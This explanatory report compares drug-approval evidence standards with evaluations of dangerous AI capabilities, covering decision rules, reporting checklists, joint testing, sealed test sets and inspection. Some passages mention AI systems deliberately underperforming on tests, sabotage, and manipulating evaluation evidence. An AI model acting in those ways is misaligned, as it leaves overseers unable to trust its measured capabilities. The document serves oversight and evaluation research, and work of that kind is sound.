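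| Rule | What somebody has to show | Outcome after 4 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval, applied to AI | The developer shows that the model is below the threshold | No clearance |
| Release unless danger is shown | A critic or tester shows that it is above | Release |
| Precautionary safeguards | The developer can't exclude that it is above | Release with extra protection |

In drug approval, the sponsor must prove that its drug works, so a trial too small to show whether it does counts against the sponsor. The rule in the middle row instead favours developers who run small trials, which discourages them from running larger ones.

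Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop development if an evaluation reveals unacceptable danger, or if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind a reassuring evaluation. For high-risk systems, outside experts would have to judge that those assumptions hold with very high probability. But they think many of the assumptions can't be justified today, especially the assumption that testers have brought out everything an autonomous system can do, so their rule would probably halt much frontier development immediately. That follows from the formula if one accepts a very high cost ratio and a substantial chance that the tests can't detect the danger, and people who reject the conclusion should say which of the two they dispute.

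### Applying safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. These are stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, including classifiers that block requests for help with weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company called the decision "precautionary and provisional" because it couldn't clearly rule out the risk.

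The cost rule shows why this can be sensible. So far it has offered only two choices, to clear the model or not. Take a false alarm as one unit of cost and a false clearance as 50. Suppose that safeguards cost 0.1 units, in annoyed customers and wrongly refused questions, and prevent 90 percent of the harm. The expected costs are then

$$\text{release as is: }50p,\qquad \text{release with safeguards: }0.1+5p,\qquad \text{withhold: }1-p$$

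Releasing the model as it is has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is below 0.2 percent, withholding it does when $p$ is above 15 percent, and applying safeguards does in between. At 10 percent, a developer should therefore apply safeguards without waiting for a test to settle whether the model is dangerous.

However, the benefit depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only half of the harm, the range in which they are the best choice shrinks to between 0.4 and 3.5 percent, and at 10 percent the developer should withhold the model. A precautionary decision therefore relies less on evidence from the capability test and more on evidence that the safeguards work.

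By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic thought the lower weapons threshold, CB-1, had "likely" been crossed, according to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*. That made the protections more important. But in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had not covered some traffic for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this was the most serious thing in the company's report. The failure affected contractors' chats, and we can't tell from the headline number how many of them were dangerous. Still, anyone who had assumed during those months that the safeguards always worked would have underestimated the risk.

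Under its current policy, Anthropic judges capabilities and safeguards together. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the product or stealing the model. Anthropic doesn't quantify "strong" or "significantly", but it varies the standard with the stakes. When sabotage by an AI system first becomes plausible, a fairly simple argument that the system is too weak may be enough. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic wants "very high evidentiary standards", partly because the AI might have manipulated the evidence.

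These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't. It does promise to publish Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The burden of proof in the recommendations resembles that of drug approval, but Anthropic makes its own decision by weighing the benefits and risks itself.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right. Models on either side of the threshold then score about the same, so $K$ is close to 1 and the test leaves the prior almost unchanged.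 The rating has to come from other evidence and judgement.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about its model as a reason for caution when it paused some work on Astra that month. So both companies have moved away from "release unless danger is shown", at least for their most serious thresholds. Neither has published the probability of danger at which it would change its decision.

### Fixed levels or discretion

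A fixed level of evidence, such as odds of 1 to 50, has disadvantages. Models come out faster than anyone can run large trials on them, so evaluators held to a strict level often could not reach a decision in time. With few past harms to learn from, both the prior and the cost ratio are partly guesses, and dividing one by the other can look more scientific than it is. Capabilities also outgrow the tests, so a developer that promised in 2024 to rely on a particular benchmark might now be using a saturated one.

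People can also meet a fixed level of evidence with poor studies. Prasad and Makary point out that even four trials can mislead if the control group gets an outdated treatment or the sponsor devises the analysis after the trials. Similarly, a developer could produce 299 clean attempts by giving the agent too few tokens.

The case for fixed levels is that discretion tends to favour whoever has it, a complaint critics have made about FDA. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes the objection that the one-trial default is inconsistent with recent rejections in which FDA wanted more evidence. AJMC, a medical news outlet, contrasts the default with FDA's increased scrutiny of vaccines. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills calls for rigorous standards that apply to every product and don't vary with "political, personal and scientific whims".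 In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials interviewed were concerned about how FDA had developed and announced the policy.

AI developers have more discretion than the FDA, and they also have a financial interest in the result. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that the move to version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. A flexible policy may well lead to better decisions when the company is careful, but outsiders have no way to tell whether the company made an exception after careful thought or because it was convenient.

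FDA can accept a looser significance level for some drugs, but with a safeguard that the companies' policies lack. The sponsor must justify the level, write it down before the trial and get FDA's agreement, so it can't choose the level alone or after seeing the results.

AI evaluators could copy this without agreeing on one number for every model. Before testing, the developer would publish its prior, the cost ratio, the $K$ it needs and the chance it assigns to the test being blind. An outside body would set the ratio and could reject the prior. If the results then fell short of $K$, the developer could still seek release, but it would have to argue openly for changing one of those numbers, and the outside body would decide.

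## Reporting results so that another authority can rely on them

An outside body that rules on a developer's evidence usually hasn't run the tests itself, so it must judge from a report whether they would have detected a dangerous ability if the model had one. Drug regulators routinely work from reports too. A company often sends the results of one set of trials to agencies in Europe, Japan, the United States and elsewhere, and each agency has to assess trials that took place largely in other countries.

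### How one drug regulator can use another country's evidence

ICH's 1995 guideline E3 sets a fixed structure for clinical study reports. The sponsor states how many patients entered the trial, how many left and why, which patients it excluded from each analysis, and how the analysis departed from the plan. The appendices contain the protocol with its amendments, the randomisation list, the statistical methods and listings for individual patients. Under E3, the report should contain enough detail for an authority to repeat the critical analyses itself. Because the order is fixed, a reviewer at any authority knows where to look for the excluded patients and notices if that part is missing.

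A well-organised report could still describe a badly run trial, so ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6, covers who is responsible for what, how staff record data, and how the sponsor checks the clinics. ICH rewrote it in 2025 and added an annex in June 2026. One of its aims is to let regulators accept data from one another's territory. Clinics keep the original records and open them to inspectors, who can compare a blood pressure in the sponsor's report with the one in the patient's chart. Agencies visit only a fraction of clinics, but any clinic could be visited.

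E17, adopted in 2017, covers trials that run in several regions under one protocol. Before the trial, the sponsor considers what might make the drug's effect vary between regions, such as genetics, diet or medical practice, and decides how many patients each region should contribute. The sponsor doesn't normally try to get a significant result in every region. Suppose a drug works equally well everywhere and a trial with 90 percent power has five regions of equal size. Each region has only about a 30 percent chance of a significant result, and there is a 32 percent chance that the drug looks worse than placebo in at least one region. An odd regional result is therefore a reason to look for an explanation, but only weak evidence of a real difference.

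E17 also says that when authorities can't agree on a primary endpoint, the protocol can name a different one for each, without a correction for multiple tests, because each authority bases its decision on only one endpoint. AI institutes could do the same. One might want the success rate per attempt with safeguards on, and another the chance of at least one success in ten attempts with safeguards off. A single set of runs could serve both if it included both conditions and the plan named each institute's endpoint.

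Access to the underlying data matters as much as the report. FDA receives data on individual patients in a standard electronic format and often reruns the analysis. In the diabetes trial described earlier, the FDA reviewer needed the individual readings in order to include the ones the sponsor had discarded. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied more on the company's own analyses, but it began a pilot with raw data in 2022.

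The same applies to the agent that attacked 50 practice servers. Its success rate was 12, 16, 18 or 20 percent, depending on how the evaluator counted crashes, refusals and lucky finds. A second authority could quickly calculate all four rates from a list of the 50 outcomes with a reason for each, but could not derive the other three from a reported score of 12 percent alone.

### From a draft to a shared standard

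An ICH guideline goes through five formal steps. Experts from the agencies and industry agree on a technical text, and the regulators endorse it as a draft. Each region then publishes the draft for comment, and the experts revise it. In the fourth step, the regulatory members adopt the final version, and in the fifth, each puts it into effect in its own region. E9 took about three years from the decision to write it to adoption. E20, on adaptive designs, is still in the third step.

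Agencies that adopt E9 commit to the same principles of evidence, but each still makes its own decision. In June 2021, FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain. Six months later, the EMA's committee recommended refusing it because it thought that the main trials conflicted and that nobody had established a link between removing plaques and helping patients. Both agencies followed E9 and reviewed largely the same trials, but they disagreed about using plaque removal as a surrogate for benefit to patients.

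Authorities can also disagree because they weigh mistakes differently. Given the same test result and the same prior, an authority that considers a false clearance 50 times as bad as a false alarm could clear a model that another, using a ratio of 1,000, would refuse. A shared standard would prevent a further dispute about the quality of the test, but authorities could still disagree about how to weigh mistakes.

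### What the AI documents ask for

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a regulatory standard. The code is voluntary, but the obligations in the EU's AI Act are binding, and a developer that doesn't sign the code must show some other way that it complies with them. The code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. The International Network notes in a footnote that they must also demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must be true of the test, apply to the world outside it, and come out the same when someone repeats the test.

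The code requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as relevant attackers could, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They must also define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on capabilities, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that elicitation was weak. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

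The main American text is NIST AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments due by 31 March. NIST's AI centre had listed no final version among its announcements by early December, and the International Network's July document still cited the draft, so it is best to treat it as a draft.

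Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through these practices one by one, from defining the objective to reporting "qualified claims", including the emerging practice of releasing transcripts. Its main objection is that the draft treats repeated trials of each item chiefly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repetition should be a basic requirement, because an agent that always fails the same tasks differs from one that fails unpredictably, even if they have the same average score.

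California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

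| | EU code, safety and security chapter | NIST AI 800-2 | International Network | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In use; a voluntary way to meet binding law | Draft; voluntary | Published; voluntary | In force; binding |
| Sample size | No number | Trade-off between cost and uncertainty | Power analysis where possible | Silent |
| Uncertainty | Safety margin has to allow for it | Statistical analysis of the sources of variation | Standard errors or intervals | Silent |
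| Elicitation | At least match relevant attackers | Covered as "performance optimisation" | Separate data for tuning and testing; log every change | Silent |
| Thresholds | Developer defines measurable tiers and justifies them | Silent in its list of practices | Silent; interpreting results is out of scope | Developer publishes its own |
| Preregistration | Silent | Silent in its list of practices | Defined in the glossary only | Silent |
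| Independent checking | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Sharing of details and transcripts | Full logs, so that others can verify | Developer discloses any outside role |

None of the four sets a minimum number of attempts or a maximum risk of false clearance. A developer could test a model 50 times or 5,000 times and claim to have followed any of them. The EU's AI Office could object that 50 attempts aren't rigorous, but it would have to argue this case by case. "State of the art" is only as demanding as current practice, and most published evaluations are small.

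The International Network's glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes a strict version, in which evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and the draft report before they start work on the model. The body of the document never tells evaluators to do this. The document also excludes uplift studies, red-teaming and expert assessment from its scope, and covers agent tests only briefly. These make up most of the methods developers use to judge dangerous capabilities.

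NIST has begun to fill one of these gaps with a draft on uplift studies, which it opened for comment on 24 November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026; SI is short for super intelligence). The comment period lasts until 22 February 2027, so American evaluators won't have a final text before then. The guidelines for randomised trials described earlier come from researchers and are not binding.

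Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had finished on 3 August a framework for testing advanced models, but hadn't disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. A foreign regulator can't give much weight to a pass under rules it hasn't read.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress for stronger rules, none of them law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, putting them in roughly the position of a drug sponsor. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see how the developer produced its results. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards.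 Under any of the three, officials who wanted to block a model would need to decide how much evidence is enough, which the documents in the table don't specify.

### What happens when several institutes run the same test

Common rules are of little use if two competent teams follow them and get different answers. Government institutes have been testing for this in joint exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which tested agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and the other covered hacking.

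For the hacking part, the institutes of the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models, called E and F, on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 tasks of a similar benchmark, Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same tools, and a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.) Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time.

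This design is good for finding out which settings matter. It is less good for measuring how far two teams would disagree if they ran an identical test, because the teams and the settings changed together. With that limitation, these were the main differences:

| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 percent; Model F was much less sensitive |
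| Prompt, with added reasoning instructions or an example | Model E's Intercode score fell from 67.5 percent to about 62 percent; Model F's fell from 56.5 to as low as 50.8 percent |
| Python tool removed | Scores fell somewhat, while token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no gain for Model E on Cybench |
| Ten attempts per task instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

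In a statistical model that included all the variations together, only temperature had a clear effect, and only for Model E. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting. So most of the differences in the table are modest, which is encouraging for authorities that want to use one another's results.

However, the temperature result also shows why reports should include other sampling settings. Seah and colleagues think Model F was less sensitive to temperature because its set-up used top-p and top-k settings that restricted the model to its more likely words, while Model E's did not. A team that reported only the temperature would have left out this probable explanation, and another team repeating the test with different defaults could get a different score without knowing why.

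Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem than the settings. A keyword search found signs of such faults, such as a missing file or an unavailable service, in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13 percent of Model E's. Both models failed one task in all ten attempts, and in one transcript the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a browser. In another task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. The keyword search is crude, and a better model might have worked around many of these faults, but in a rule-out test they all make clearance more likely.

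Two institutes can also appear to disagree only because they use different summary statistics. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57 percent of the Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 49 percent. Two institutes with identical transcripts would therefore publish very different numbers if one reported the average success rate across attempts and the other counted a task as solved after a single success.

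Singapore and South Korea have tried a design that better isolates the effect of the team. According to Singapore AISI (2026), the two institutes agreed on the main features of the agent and on the scoring criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether this affected the findings. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* adds that human and automated graders can disagree because they see a task and its context differently. Independent environments are a stronger check than a rerun because a shared environment would have given both institutes the same misnamed file. FDA may prefer two trials with different designs for the same reason.

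*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of a usable report. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026, a week after its release and four days before its weights were due to be published. The report gives the number of tasks and attempts, the token limit and 95 percent confidence intervals. It also discloses that the American models used for comparison had their safeguards switched off, and that the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the choice of tests.

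With these details, another authority can do its own calculations. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks of an exploit-writing benchmark, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. If the tasks were independent, 0 of 41 would exclude success rates above about 7 percent, with a 5 percent risk of false clearance. But all 41 tasks involve flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so they may not be independent, and the result doesn't cover other targets.

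Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. The 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3 to 45 percent, compared with 35 to 93 percent for a model that succeeded in 7 of 10. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They noted that the simulation has no active defenders, and they did not claim that any capability was absent.

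### Checklists for AI reports

STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks introduced earlier, is the nearest AI equivalent to E3. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has six groups of criteria:

- **Threat relevance:** the capability and threat in question, an example item, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability.
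- **Test construction and grading:** the number and type of items, how the developer made and checked the grading criteria, and how well graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used.
- **Model performance:** typical scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people performed and who they were, or why a human comparison wasn't suitable.
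- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would have falsified it and whether the developer preregistered that, forecasts for the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

The last group goes beyond E3 in useful ways. Readers may learn, for example, that staff had two days to interpret the results and that one of them objected, which no confidence interval would show.

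McCaslin and colleagues deliberately limited STREAM to the quality of reporting, leaving out the quality of the evaluation and of its conclusions about risk. A developer could therefore meet every criterion with 20 questions, a weak prompt and a wide confidence interval, as long as it disclosed all three. This disclosure is still useful because it lets a reader reject the result for the right reason. E3 has the same limitation, but drug regulators use it together with E9 and E6, which cover design and conduct, while STREAM has no such accompanying standards yet.

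The documents discussed in earlier sections would do unevenly on this checklist. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a human baseline, but doesn't say which results would have ruled the higher weapons threshold in or out. OpenAI's August statement on Astra would fail most of the criteria. (STREAM wasn't written for cyber tests, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be easy to extend.)

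Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed evaluators and policy staff, and built *Evaluation Cards*, a newer tool for reports on benchmarks of every kind. It automatically collects published results, flags what is missing, and traces headline scores back to their source. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to one outside organisation's run of a subset called MATH-500. Developers don't have to fill in another form, which is an advantage because few have filled in such forms in the past.

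The researchers applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark that only one party had reported | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differed by more than the 5% limit | 51.9% |

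The last two rows are the most relevant to an authority that wants to rely on another organisation's score. Almost nobody checks published scores, and when a second organisation does report one, the two differ noticeably about half the time. Developers also gave fewer details than outside parties. Where both had reported the same result, the developers had given none of the basic settings and the outside parties had given 16.6 percent of them.

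These figures cover benchmark reporting in general, mostly for ordinary abilities, so they don't show how complete the dangerous-capability sections of system cards are. The completeness score depends on the researchers' own list of fields, and an automatic collector can miss a detail that a developer published in an unusual place. Ghosh and colleagues also left pre-test commitments, such as a preregistered protocol, to other systems, so a regulator couldn't tell from even a perfect card whether the developer chose its endpoint before or after seeing the scores.

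### Letting others check what nobody should publish

E3 is written for sponsors who can hand over nearly everything. A patient's blood pressure readings need to be kept private, but they don't help anyone hurt people. The tasks and transcripts from a test of biological weapons capabilities might help someone do so, and publishing them would also let developers train models specifically for the test. Yet sceptical readers often most need the details that a developer has most reason to withhold.

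The simplest solution is a confidential annex. Under the EU code, a developer gives the AI Office a full report on the model and publishes a summary where needed. California lets a developer remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the complete version for five years. This works well for the authority that receives the annex, but an authority in another country sees only the summary, which gives it little to rely on unless the two governments agree to share the annex.

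McCaslin and colleagues suggest an attestation for such cases. The developer shows the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from it in the public report. The institute could confirm that there were 299 tasks, that the plan was dated before the first scored attempt, and that the number of runs in the server logs matches the number in the report. A foreign regulator could use each of those facts without seeing the tasks, whereas a general statement that the institute had reviewed the evaluation would be worth little.

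Another option is a sealed test set, which the developer never sees. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to its road map (NIST, 2026), researchers provide unpublished datasets with a task for each, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. NIST will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks. It also hopes to make the system secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data.

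PYMNTS reported that AITE's first tests require models to interpret images from quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST has warned that results on so few datasets may not predict how a model performs elsewhere, and that a published score is not an endorsement. AITE doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but the arrangement would suit such a test quite well because a neutral body holds the tasks, every model gets the same ones, and several authorities can use the result.

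Sealed tests can still leak. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could record the questions. For a dangerous capability, the model should therefore run on the tester's computers or under an audited agreement. A leak also becomes more likely as more institutes hold the test. If each institute had a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, ten institutes would have an 18 percent chance of at least one leak. It is safer for one institute to keep the tasks and for the others to send it their models or observers.

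A sealed test also becomes less reliable with use, because a developer that submits one version after another and sees each score will gradually learn what lowers it, even without seeing a question. The tester can limit submissions, return only a pass or fail, and replace some of the tasks each year. Replacing tasks makes results from different years harder to compare, so the tester should keep a few old ones for comparison.

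Inspection is the option closest to drug regulation, and the only one that can show how the developer behaved before the official test. An inspector could search the logs for unreported runs and for agents that failed because of broken tools. Governments already have some access of this kind: the British and American institutes could test leading American models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Developers reasonably worry about their trade secrets, but drug companies also let inspectors see confidential records.

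An inspector can check a random sample of transcripts instead of reading them all. If at least 5 percent of the runs scored as failures contain a broken tool or an overlooked success, a random sample of 59 has at least a 95 percent chance of including at least one such run. The EU code requires developers to include in their report at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and lets the AI Office ask for more. Five samples have a 97 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects half of the runs, but only a 23 percent chance of revealing one that affects 5 percent, so the AI Office should usually ask for more. The inspector should also choose the sample, because a developer could leave out embarrassing transcripts.
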